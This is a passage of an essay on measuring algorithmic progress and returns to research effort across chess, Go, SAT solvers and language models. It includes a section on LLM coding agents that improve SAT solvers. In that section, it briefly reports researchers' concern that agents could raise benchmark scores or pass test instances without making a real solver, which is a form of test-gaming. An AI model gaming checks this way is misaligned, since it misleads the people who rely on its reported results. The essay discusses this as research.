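In the comments on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, a participant argued that the large gains came mainly from new hardware, which made neural networks practical, and that the algorithms came from comparatively old literature. KataGo, running on a single processor core with one playout per move, is ranked 5 dan on the Online Go Server. Old programs can't reach that rank even on large clusters. The participant concluded that training accounted for most of what Christiano wanted to measure.

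Christiano agreed that better network designs and training methods differ from better tree search, but he still counted them as improvements produced by research. He thought the returns to research in other areas were some evidence about the returns in neural networks.

KataGo's results favour Christiano on this point. If the methods had already been finished and only the hardware was missing, Wu could not have cut the computation needed for training so much on the same model of GPU. Several of his techniques adapted earlier ideas, but the saving still counts as algorithmic progress. The hardware explanation is more convincing for the timing of AlphaGo, since training was too expensive to be worth attempting much earlier. Algorithms still affect the date, because a 50-fold saving makes a training run affordable about 11 years sooner if computing power doubles every two years.

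The two views lead to different ways of counting:

| Rule | Treatment of training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal playing computing | Free | Credits algorithms with everything the network learned |
| Equal playing computing, excluding knowledge too costly for the old period | Removes most networks | Moves most of the gain from learning to hardware |
| Equal strength, comparing training computing | Measures it directly | Credits algorithms with savings such as KataGo's |
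| Total computing | Spreads it over all the games played | Depends on how many games people play |

The participant's view implies the second rule, which is close to what Christiano proposed for his chess experiment, where he had imagined using a version of Stockfish from before it had a neural network. This rule works in chess, which has strong engines without networks, but is of little use in Go. *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that nobody found successful hand-written rules for playing Go, and that programs had to learn their knowledge. Treating training methods as algorithmic progress implies the third rule, which better suits Christiano's question about the returns to research but can't be used to compare AlphaGo with programs that never trained.

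If a comparison counts training compute, it must also count the compute used to generate any games taken from another program. *Chessformer* (2026) describes generating self-play games as by far the most compute-intensive part of AlphaZero's method, and skips it by training new networks on games that Leela had already played. Counting only the new training would greatly understate the compute needed by someone starting from nothing.

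## Allowing for the research effort spent on a problem

The rates of progress so far are all per year, but a forecaster who expects research effort to grow quickly needs to know the gain per unit of effort. If one programmer doubled an engine's efficiency in a year, a team of ten might do much better, but if the doubling took a hundred programmers, even keeping up that pace would require a large team.

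### The narrow-problem argument

Some critics think progress in chess and Go mostly reflects the effort spent on them. Neither game has much practical use, and people improve programs for them largely for the contests and publicity. Enough people working on a game can exploit every regularity in its fixed set of rules, which someone working on a general method can't do. On this view, the ratings show how much progress people can make on a narrow problem with a great deal of effort, and a forecaster who expects the same rate on a broad problem, or on one that few people work on, will overestimate progress.

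The argument assumes that the problems are narrow, that people invested heavily in them, and that the gains don't carry over to other problems.

Chess and Go are narrow problems, although SAT isn't, but narrowness is a reason to distrust their records only if it makes progress faster. The available rates don't show that it does. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates that the efficiency of Stockfish grew by 55% a year from 2013, doubling roughly every year and a half. For computer vision, which has far more uses, it cites a doubling every nine months. Web browsers also have broad uses. In the 2013 discussion of Grace's report, a participant pointed out that a 2012 browser ran JavaScript, the language of interactive web pages, 134 times as fast as a 2002 browser on the same hardware. That is also a doubling about every year and a half, although the figure comes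 from the only benchmark that ran on both browsers.

Go did not receive heavy investment before 2013. Grace found that individuals or pairs wrote many of the main programs, including Zen, Crazy Stone and Pachi, and that university groups wrote most of the others, such as MoGo and Fuego. Together they improved Go programs by about a stone a year. Heavy investment describes AlphaGo much better, since DeepMind had far more people and hardware than its rivals.

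In chess, it is harder to say who did the work. Houdini, the top-rated engine in 2013, had a single author, Robert Houdart. He told an interviewer that he did all the development himself, but he credited the open-source engine Stockfish with inspiring the way Houdini uses several processor cores. He took many search and evaluation techniques from another open-source engine, IPPOLIT. People also sent him positions that Houdini played badly, and some donated hardware for testing. Counting Houdini as one person's work would leave out these contributions.

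Grace collected mostly outputs because research effort is hard to measure. Even if a project belongs to one person, an outsider seldom knows how many hours that person spent on it or how many of the ideas came from other people. She also looked for signs that open-source engines had sped up progress in general, as many in the field believed, but found none in the ratings.

The claim that gains don't carry over from one problem to another could be about techniques or about rates of improvement. In the comments on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, a critic described progress in chess as an accumulation of narrow tricks, such as compact ways to store positions and tables of openings and endings. A table of chess endings is useless to a SAT solver, but a forecaster doesn't need the techniques to carry over, as long as a given increase in effort produces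 a similar gain in efficiency on both problems. Some techniques also carry over. In Wu's tests of KataGo, the techniques that did not depend directly on the rules of Go saved more training than the ones that did.

### Slow refinement or new ideas

The same critic thought chess was a biased choice because its progress had been slow and steady. The critic argued that people have worked on it for so long only because nobody found one huge breakthrough that settled it. On other problems, a single paper might reduce the computing needed by 20 orders of magnitude, or about 66 doublings.

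Christiano replied that he knew of very few such cases on problems anyone cared about, because people usually found the breakthrough before the problem mattered. A participant in the 2013 discussion had mentioned one possible case, verifiable computation, in which a computer proves to its user that it did a calculation correctly. Researchers in that field had reported a gain of 20 orders of magnitude in three years. This arguably fits Christiano's view, since the method would have been too slow for practical use before the gain.

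He did accept that board games are a selected group. People began working on them early because there was an obvious way to start, and he thought the same was true of SAT and factoring. This selection works against the narrow-problem argument, because unusually heavy investment in chess would make its record overstate progress elsewhere, whereas a lack of breakthroughs in chess would make its record understate that progress. Nobody has measured either bias well enough to say which is larger.

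Another critic of Grace's report objected to the kind of research it covered. In areas like SAT and scheduling, hundreds of researchers study one specific problem in great depth to make solutions slightly better. The critic thought progress towards general thinking ability depends more on creative pioneers who see a problem in a new way and find a fairly simple design that works. The critic suggested studying younger fields and asking people in those fields how much recent breakthroughs had surprised them.

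Christiano answered a similar point by saying that machine learning is also "a slow accumulation of little tricks". KataGo partly supports this, because several techniques that each saved a modest amount of training together saved a lot. Stockfish has had years of small improvements and one large jump in 2020, when its developers adopted a neural network.

Christiano also thought that someone who studies several areas will predict progress in a new one better than someone who dismisses each area because it is different. If doubling research effort doubled performance in a few areas, he would take that as evidence about neural networks. If such returns were rare, he would be sceptical of them even if the early data on neural networks showed them. This is a reasonable way to use chess and SAT, but it requires measuring research effort. Christiano could not look up a figure for chess, and he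 offered a prize of $100 to $1,000 for plausible estimates of total investment in chess engines.

### Returns to research effort

Effort can be counted in doublings too. Suppose programs for some problem become 16 times as efficient (four doublings) while the total effort ever spent on the problem grows 32-fold (five doublings). The return is then 4/5, or 0.8 doublings of efficiency per doubling of cumulative effort.

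Erdil and colleagues, who were then at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, use a slightly more general model by the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is efficiency, I is the research effort per year, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how the speed of progress depends on the number of people working at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but if it is lower, the gain is smaller because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become as programs get better. If β is 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate once efficiency has doubled.

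The return is r = λ/β. When λ is 1 and the starting level is small enough to ignore, r is the number of doublings of efficiency per doubling of cumulative effort, as in the example above.

If people do all the research, nothing special happens when r passes one. In the long run, efficiency grows r times as fast as effort, and a team of constant size makes slower and slower progress at any positive β. The value matters when better programs do the research, as in the intelligence explosion that Grace had in mind. Suppose that doubling the programs' efficiency also doubles the research effort, and that λ is 1:

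| Return r | Time for each doubling of efficiency |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer than the one before |
| 1 | Same as the one before |
| 1.25 | 13% shorter than the one before |

In the last row, if the first doubling took a year, the model would predict infinitely many doublings in less than eight years. No real process could do that, so the model must fail at some point, but it might hold for several doublings first.

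The threshold for r can be below 1. Erdil and colleagues also describe an economy that reinvests part of its output in capital, such as machines, and uses that capital for research. Growth then accelerates if r + α exceeds 1, where α measures how strongly output depends on capital. If α were 0.3, growth would accelerate with any r above 0.7.

### Stockfish

Erdil and colleagues' best data come from Stockfish. They had 255 measurements of its strength, and they measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the computer network where developers test proposed changes. They counted each gain of about 99 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency.

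The best fit has a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, which gives a return of 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15. The range within two standard errors is about 0.5 to 1.1, so the return could be above or below one.

Dividing the growth rate of efficiency (55% a year) by that of testing (23% a year) gives a return of 2.4, almost three times as high. This simple ratio credits all the progress to the growth in testing. If the number of daily tests had stayed constant, Stockfish would still have improved, and the ratio would have been infinite. The ratio works well only in special cases, such as when effort and efficiency have both grown exponentially for a long time.

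The Stockfish data at least show a link between effort and progress. A model in which the amount of testing makes no difference fits significantly worse (p ≈ 0.004) and predicts the last fifth of the data slightly worse. The same test on productivity in the US economy couldn't rule out that the number of researchers makes no difference (p = 0.13), although the estimated return was about 0.25. The number of researchers and productivity had risen so closely together that 67 years of data contained about as much information on their separate effects as three independent observations. The amount of testing on Fishtest tracked Stockfish's efficiency much less closely.

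The conversion from ratings to efficiency is a weak point. In this model, the estimated return is inversely proportional to the number of rating points per doubling. It would be one at 82 points, and about 1.2 instead of 0.825 at the forum rule of 70. In the Stockfish project's tests of version 14, doubling the thinking time added about 62 points in short games and 38 in longer ones, which would raise the return to 1.3 or 2.2. Using a single rate for a whole decade of Stockfish versions therefore makes the estimate much more uncertain than its standard error suggests.

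The number of tests is also a weak measure of effort. A test of a slightly different number in the evaluation function counts as much as a test of a new search method, and the hours developers spend thinking don't count. Fishtest also has no record of work done elsewhere, including the research that produced the kind of neural network behind the biggest gain in the data.

Widening the measure of research effort creates a different problem, because the result depends on whom we count. Suppose an engine's efficiency doubles three times while its team grows from one person to eight and the number of people working on game programs worldwide grows from 100 to 200. The team has doubled three times and the worldwide group once, so the ratio of efficiency doublings to effort doublings is 1 if we count the team and 3 if we count everyone. Erdil and colleagues warn that narrow measures often grow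 much faster in a new field because they start from a small base.

Effort may also respond to progress. If developers run more tests when they have promising ideas, some of the progress attributed to testing is due to the ideas, and the estimated return to testing is too high. If they run more tests when progress stalls, the estimate is too low. The usual remedy is to find something that changes the amount of testing but can't affect progress in any other way, perhaps an unexpected failure of the test servers. Erdil and colleagues could not find a suitable variable with enough data.

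### SAT solvers and other software

For four other areas, Erdil and colleagues had just one overall rate of progress each. They measured effort by the number of different authors with papers on the subject in OpenAlex, a database of research publications. The doubling times for authors in this table follow from their growth ratios:

| Area | Period | Efficiency doubles every | Authors double every | Median return | 90% interval |
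|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 10 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

Reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error, and efficiency there refers to the amount of experience a program needs, not to computing power.

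Allowing for effort changes the ranking. Efficiency in computer vision doubled more than twice as fast as in SAT solving, but the number of authors grew so quickly that each doubling of effort seems to have produced less improvement than it did in SAT. If these figures are right, the narrow-problem argument is directed at the wrong field, because a forecaster who ignores effort would be misled more by the recent growth of computer vision than by decades of investment in SAT.

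The SAT figure is the least secure of the four because nobody measured the two-year doubling time. The Time Leap Challenge concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware, and Erdil and colleagues derived the doubling time by combining this conclusion with the usual rule that hardware performance doubles every two years. By that rule, hardware would have improved about 1,000-fold over the 20 years between the two machines. But each solver ran on one core, and the newer machine's clock was only 5.6 times as fast, so the real gain was probably far smaller. If solvers gained only half as many doublings as Erdil and colleagues assumed, the simple ratio for SAT falls from 4.2 to 2.1.

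Counting authors is also an odd way to measure the effort that goes into solvers. Someone who publishes one theoretical paper on the difficulty of random formulas counts as much as someone who spends all year improving Kissat. If the number of people writing solvers grew faster than the number of SAT authors overall, the estimated return is too high.

Because there is only one rate of progress per area, the results also depend on what Erdil and colleagues assumed beforehand. They started with a very wide range of possible returns, from 0.03 to 37 with 90% probability, and the data narrowed it considerably. But one observation can't show whether the model is right, and the intervals in the table were calculated assuming that it is. Erdil and colleagues describe these conclusions as tentative. The intervals for the three areas other than SAT all include values below one.

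### Solvers that AI agents improve

Since 2025, counting authors or hours has become an even worse way to measure the effort behind SAT solvers, because AI systems now do some of the work. These systems use large language models (LLMs), which can write code. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes a common method in which the LLM proposes a change to a solver, other software compiles the new version and times it on sample formulas, and the results guide the next proposal.

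Early systems changed only small parts of a solver or brought modest gains. Sheng and Huang (2025), in *SolSearch*, reported an 11% better PAR-2 score for Z3, a widely used solver. NVIDIA's SATLUTION went further by letting coding agents, LLMs that can edit and run programs, change a whole solver (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025, *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*). The agents started with the code of five solvers from the 2024 competition. In each cycle, one LLM planned changes and another wrote them. The new solver then had to pass correctness checks, including verification of its proofs of unsatisfiability, before it ran on all 400 instances from that competition.

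After 70 cycles, Yu and colleagues tested the resulting solvers on the 2025 instances, which the agents had not used. Their three best solvers solved 347, 345 and 344 instances, while the official winner and runner-up solved 334 and 331 on the same machines. A lead of 13 instances is large, because the two best human teams' entries often differ by only a few. But Yu and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, so it isn't an official competition result.

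They also describe the 2025 winner as human-designed, which seems to be only partly true. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, report that the winner's developers had also used LLMs to optimise it, so both solvers in the comparison had help from AI.

Green and colleagues had agents write solvers from scratch, each for a single family of formulas. For each of 189 families, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol received 80% of the instances, and the researchers kept the other 20% for evaluation. Writing a solver took an hour and a half and cost $37 on average, or about $7,000 for all 189. The specialised solvers were five times as fast on average as earlier competition winners, including the time needed to check their answers. On 64% of the families, they matched or beat the best of four past winners.

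Many of these solvers don't use the standard algorithms. One detects formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves them unsatisfiable by counting, because the rooks would need more rows than the board has. A CDCL solver can need enormous proofs for similar formulas, such as those that encode the pigeonhole principle.

These results support one part of the narrow-problem argument. Exploiting the structure of one kind of formula gave 2.3 doublings on average, and most of these solvers would be little use on other kinds. The results also weaken the argument's assumption that such gains require heavy investment. A general solver can benefit too if it recognises many kinds of formula. Green and colleagues report that a solver built from over a hundred of their prototypes won the SAT track of the 2026 competition. They presumably mean the ranking for satisfiable instances, since the overall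 main-track winner combined Kissat with Satsuma.

### Measuring effort when agents do the work

Yu and colleagues put the total cost of SATLUTION at under $20,000. They paid $1,938 for the LLMs and used about 90,000 hours of processor time, worth $9,000 to $13,500 at cloud prices. Most of the cost was for testing solvers rather than writing them, so a measure of effort that counts only researchers, or only the use of LLMs, would miss it.

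This total leaves out the researchers' own time. They wrote the software that checks and times the solvers, and the first set of rules for the agents. In an early trial of 20 cycles without those rules, seven solvers failed and eight were much slower. Fully automatic operation still often went wrong later, and the researchers had to help with crashes and incorrect answers and suggest broader strategies. If all this took three months of one researcher's time at $200,000 a year, it would add $50,000, more than three times the cost of the computing and the LLMs.

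*LLM2SMT* (2026) also reports a need for human help. Its agent built a competitive solver from scratch for formulas that combine true-or-false variables with one other kind of reasoning, but needed considerable guidance to produce proofs that an independent program would accept.

Earlier research is a much larger omission. SATLUTION's agents started with some of the best solvers in the world, and the LLMs had probably learned from decades of published work on SAT. The training of Go programs raises the same difficulty. Suppose people had spent 1,000 years of labour on SAT solvers and SATLUTION added the equivalent of 0.2 years. If it improved efficiency by only a tenth of a doubling, the return would be about 350 doublings of efficiency per doubling of cumulative effort. A figure that high would mostly mean that labour is no longer a sensible measure of effort.

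Money is a better common unit, since it can cover salaries, processor time and the use of LLMs. But LLM prices change quickly, and the price of a single run may include little of the cost of training. If a better model does the same work for half the price, effort measured in dollars halves, although the amount of useful research may be the same.

Agents can also distort the measure of progress. When SATLUTION's feedback emphasised the number of solved instances, the agents mostly improved on unsatisfiable formulas. After Yu and colleagues added PAR-2 scores, the agents shifted towards satisfiable ones. The researchers had withheld these scores for the first 33 cycles because they worried that the agents would find odd ways to improve them without making a better solver. *Can LLMs Build a MaxSAT Solver from Papers?* (2026) raises a similar concern about code that works on the available test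 instances but doesn't implement the intended algorithm. Human developers also tune solvers to test sets, but agents can try many more changes.

Research effort is easier to record when AI agents do the work. Each of SATLUTION's 70 cycles cost about $28 in LLM use and used 1,300 hours of processor time, on average. On the 2024 instances, the agents improved quickly for the first five to ten cycles, then more slowly, and took about 50 cycles to overtake the 2025 winner. Green and colleagues also recorded the cumulative cost of every solver version that an agent submitted. No comparable record exists for the people who wrote MiniSat or Crazy Stone.

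Researchers could use such records for an experiment that was never practical with human teams. They could give identical agents budgets of $10, $20, $40 and $80 for the same family of formulas, then test the resulting solvers on instances the agents had not seen. Setting the budgets in advance would prevent promising ideas from attracting extra effort, which might happen on Fishtest. The result would apply only to that model and starting point, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment with later models to see whether the return changes.

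## Applying the results to machine learning

If machine learning progressed at the same rate as chess and SAT, its efficiency would double every year and a half to three years. Erdil and colleagues estimate that Stockfish's efficiency doubled about every 19 months, and the solving times that Grace compared across SAT competitions halved about every 3.3 years. Most of the direct measurements of machine learning show faster progress, with doubling times of two to 16 months.

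Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* starts from the rate of algorithmic progress in computer vision, then applies a "domain transfer multiplier" because progress in more general systems may be faster or slower. A forecaster who starts from chess or SAT also needs a multiplier, and its size depends on how they measure progress in machine learning.

### Fixing a level of performance

Researchers usually fix a level of performance and track how much training compute a program needs to reach it, as Wu did when he compared KataGo with ELF OpenGo. If one model needs 1,000 units of compute and another, two years later, matches it with 100, efficiency has grown tenfold. That is 3.3 doublings, so the compute needed has halved about every seven months.

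*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) applied this method to image recognition. It measured the computing needed to train a network to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The computing needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Hardware that doubled in performance every two years would have improved 11-fold in the same period.

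Few language models reach exactly the same level, so *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used a statistical model instead. It related the performance of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 to model size, the amount of training text and the date, which stands in for better algorithms. It found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. On this estimate, the multiplier from Stockfish to language models would be about 2.4, and the multiplier from Grace's SAT data would be about 5.

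The 2024 study has the same weakness as the regression of chess ratings on computing power, because algorithms and computing improved together. It also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate. Anson Ho, the study's first author, concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the objection is potentially "devastating".

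### Testing the parts of a language model

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looks for the individual improvements behind the total gain of 22,000-fold that the 2024 study reported between 2012 and 2023. Most of today's language models are Transformers, a 2017 design in which the network relates each word directly to the other words in a passage. Earlier models were often LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read one word at a time and keep a running summary.

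The researchers started with a small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They swapped one component at a time and measured how much computation the model needed to reach a fixed loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen.

| Newer choice | What the component does | Saving over the older choice |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer instead of after | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87 times |
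| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Decides how to adjust the parameters | 1.67 times |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | Tells the network the order of the words | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Transforms the signals inside each layer | 1.17 times |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Change the size of the adjustments during training | Under 1.05 times |

Together the changes saved much less than the product of their separate savings. When the researchers reverted four components at once, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, whereas multiplying the separate effects gave an expected loss of 3.55-fold. For the whole path from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, they measured a gain of 7.9 times instead of the expected 21.7. They suggest that an old part may work worse in a modern model than in the model it came from. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because comparing individual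 training runs instead of fitted curves changes the measured loss from 1.33-fold to 2.7-fold and the measured gain from 7.9 times to 5.9.

Some improvements were too hard to test on small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers. They allowed a factor of 3 for better training text, 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into units, and 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word. These bring the total to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

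### Gains that grow with computing

The researchers then trained each kind of model at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted the results with

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where C is training computing and 1.9 is their estimate of the lowest loss any model could reach on this text. The exponent α describes how quickly extra computing reduces the rest of the loss. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for one with older components and 0.067 for the LSTM.

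If a modern Transformer gets ten times the compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24 times as much as before, to match its loss. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute. The older Transformer needs only 11 times as much, so the modern Transformer's advantage over it hardly changes. In the experiments, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one loss target and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute of a typical notable model in 2017 gives an advantage of about 77 times.

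Another gain that grows with scale came from changing how developers divide computing between model size and the amount of training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with 100 times the computing make the model about 29 times as large and use 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow tenfold, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. The two rules work about equally well in the range that Kaplan's group studied, but the older one wastes more and more computing as models grow beyond that range.

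At the computing of a typical notable model in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues break the total gain down as follows:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 | 8.5 |
| From Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| All other improvements they included | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Total | about 3,360 | 11.7 |

The first two rows account for 88% of the doublings. For models with about a millionth of that compute, the total gain is about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of hardware that doubles every two years.

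The 3,360-fold total over eleven years is 2.1-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues compare it with 2.83-fold a year from the 2024 study, but a 22,000-fold gain over the same period is 2.5-fold a year, so the two estimates are closer than they appear.

The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is much better supported than the figure of 3,360. That figure is an extrapolation to the 2023 models, which used thousands of times as much computing as the largest models in the experiments. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction moves the total to 485 or 35,860, even when the fitted curves are made to match the measured losses at small scale. The LSTMs might also have done better with more tuning, since few researchers have studied how to scale them.

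### Exponential progress and no progress

Suppose developers train the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using more computing power each time. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but Gundlach and colleagues assume that its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two, which means no progress relative to that baseline. The 63% comes entirely from using an existing invention at larger scale.

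The estimate of zero progress depends on the assumed factor of two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with computing. The studies put that advantage at 7-fold and 20-fold at particular scales. If the advantage grows in this way, progress relative to an ordinary Transformer would be above zero, but the rate would still depend on the choice of reference.

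Chess engines show the same effect. Stockfish 13's advantage over Rebel was 9.6 doublings of computing on an old machine and perhaps 26 on a new one. If someone moved an unchanged Stockfish 13 to a faster machine every year and calculated how much computing Rebel would need to match it, they would record rapid algorithmic progress. If they used Stockfish 3 instead of Rebel, they would probably record almost none, because Hippke found little sign that Stockfish 13 was better adapted to bigger computers than Stockfish 3. Christiano wanted to separate this adaptation from better software, and the scaling experiments come close to doing so for language models.

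The rates in chess and machine learning look much more alike when computing is held fixed. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a 155-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 for models that use 10^18 operations, or 58% a year. This is almost the same as Stockfish's 55%, but the close match is partly luck, since Stockfish's rate would be 86% a year under the forum rule of 70 Elo points per doubling.

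Gundlach also analysed the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest that resembles the SAT competitions in some ways. Entrants train a small language model to a set loss as fast as they can, all using the same data and eight GPUs of the same type. They have cut the computing needed about 30-fold. Gundlach spreads this over the seven years since GPT-2, the 2019 model that the contest's starting point is based on, and gets a gain of 61% a year. The contest only began in 2024, and counting from then would give a more than fivefold gain a year. The longer period makes sense if entrants mostly applied ideas that researchers had found since 2019, but some of their tricks work only in this contest or at this size of model.

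### Estimates from benchmark scores

Users care more about what a model can do than about its loss, but most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) soon become too easy to be useful for tracking progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, much as Elo ratings do for players who have never met. A model should score about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability.

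They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training computing) + b

where b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. This is the subtraction method from the chess records, with k in the role of the rating points per doubling. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, since models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

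As in chess, the result depends heavily on how much extra computing is assumed to help. Two of the Llama families imply a factor of 4 or 5 a year, while the third, Llama 3.1, implies 20. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues also had to assume that better algorithms never change k, because they had too little data to test it. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that the switch to Transformers did change how much extra computing helps.

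*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by MIRI's technical governance team, measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the training compute that later developers need to match an existing capability falls. It covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the study fits a line through the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model that did so. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines.

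The individual lines range from a twofold to a 30,000-fold reduction a year, partly because some cover only a few months. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the reduction over a year would be 5^12-fold, or about 244 million-fold.

In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of computing to make up for inefficient algorithms. Removing both lowered the average from 57 to 44 but left the median at 16. The author's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

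Catching up can be much easier than advancing the frontier. Once a large model exists, developers can train a smaller one on its output, a process called distillation. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, just as compute figures for chess networks that learn from Leela's games exclude Leela's own training. Fast catch-up is therefore weak evidence that a frontier developer could advance equally fast without more compute.

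### Why the estimates differ

| Study | What the rate measures | Reduction in computing per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition at AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| The 2024 study of language models | Loss, with computing growing over time | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss compared with an LSTM, with computing growing over time | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
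| Gundlach | Loss at a fixed model size and with fixed data | 1.6-fold | 17 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores at the frontier | 6-fold | 5 months |
| MIRI | Benchmark scores when catching up | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months |

The slowest rates come from the two measurements at a small, fixed scale, and the fastest come from recent benchmark scores. Those scores also benefit from better data, post-training, and developers training their models for the benchmarks. Only some of these gains resemble those from a better search method in a SAT solver.

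Agreement between estimates can mislead as well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources with halving times of six to eight months. One is the 2024 study, and another is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The third, *The Price of Progress* (2025), measures the price of running models, not the computing needed to train them. It divides the fall in prices for open models by the fall in hardware prices and attributes the remaining threefold yearly gain to algorithms. The computing needed for training could easily fall at a different rate from the price of running models.

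Estimates from 2026 have not narrowed the range. Epoch AI's best guess, including all stages of training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. *The Closing Window* (2026) quotes rates from 3-fold to 60-fold. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulated whether AI progress could keep accelerating if computing power and the number of human researchers stayed fixed. Progress kept accelerating in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

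### Why software and hardware gains are often similar

Grace's finding that algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware roughly matches the results of other studies. The Time Leap Challenge found that algorithms and hardware contributed almost equally to progress in SAT, as did Bixby for linear programming and Epoch AI for image classification. For language models, Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year. Better algorithms and data would have produced about 0.3 of those units, or a little over half, without any growth in computing, but the estimate's range of 0.1 to 0.5 is consistent with almost any split.

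Whether algorithms and hardware contribute similar amounts depends on what counts as hardware. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly gains of 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from higher spending and 3-fold from better algorithms. Measured in doublings, algorithms contribute 83% as much as hardware and spending combined, but 2.7 times as much as better hardware alone. By contrast, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that algorithmic improvements common to all developers raised efficiency 7.5-fold (2.9 doublings), while computing at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold (12.3 doublings). It also found that some developers need up to 61 times as much computing as others for the same capability.

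Some of the similarity between the gains from hardware and algorithms may come from how they were measured. Averaging over the two orders in which the improvements can be applied, as with the SAT results, pulls both shares towards half. Researchers have also studied only a few fields, mostly ones with notable progress. If the pace of new algorithmic ideas doesn't depend on computing power, there is no deeper reason for the two gains to match.

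But faster computers may also cause algorithmic progress by making useful some ideas that weren't worthwhile before. Clause learning benefited far more from a 2019 machine than plain backtracking did, and the Transformer's advantage grows with computing power. Each new generation of hardware would then bring algorithmic gains, even if researchers had known the ideas for years.

Research also needs computing. Most of SATLUTION's cost went on testing solvers, and Stockfish's developers test their changes in huge numbers of games. Small tests may not be enough for language models. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes look good at small scale but not at large scale. If so, faster computers would lead to more discoveries by letting researchers run more and larger experiments.

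Running new programs on old machines can test whether algorithmic gains appear only at larger scale. In the Time Leap Challenge, the newer SAT solvers running on the 1999 computer solved more than twice as many instances as the older solvers did on the same machine, so much of the gain did not need a faster machine. But the result can't show how much developers would have discovered if they had run their experiments only on 1999 computers.

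### If computing stops growing

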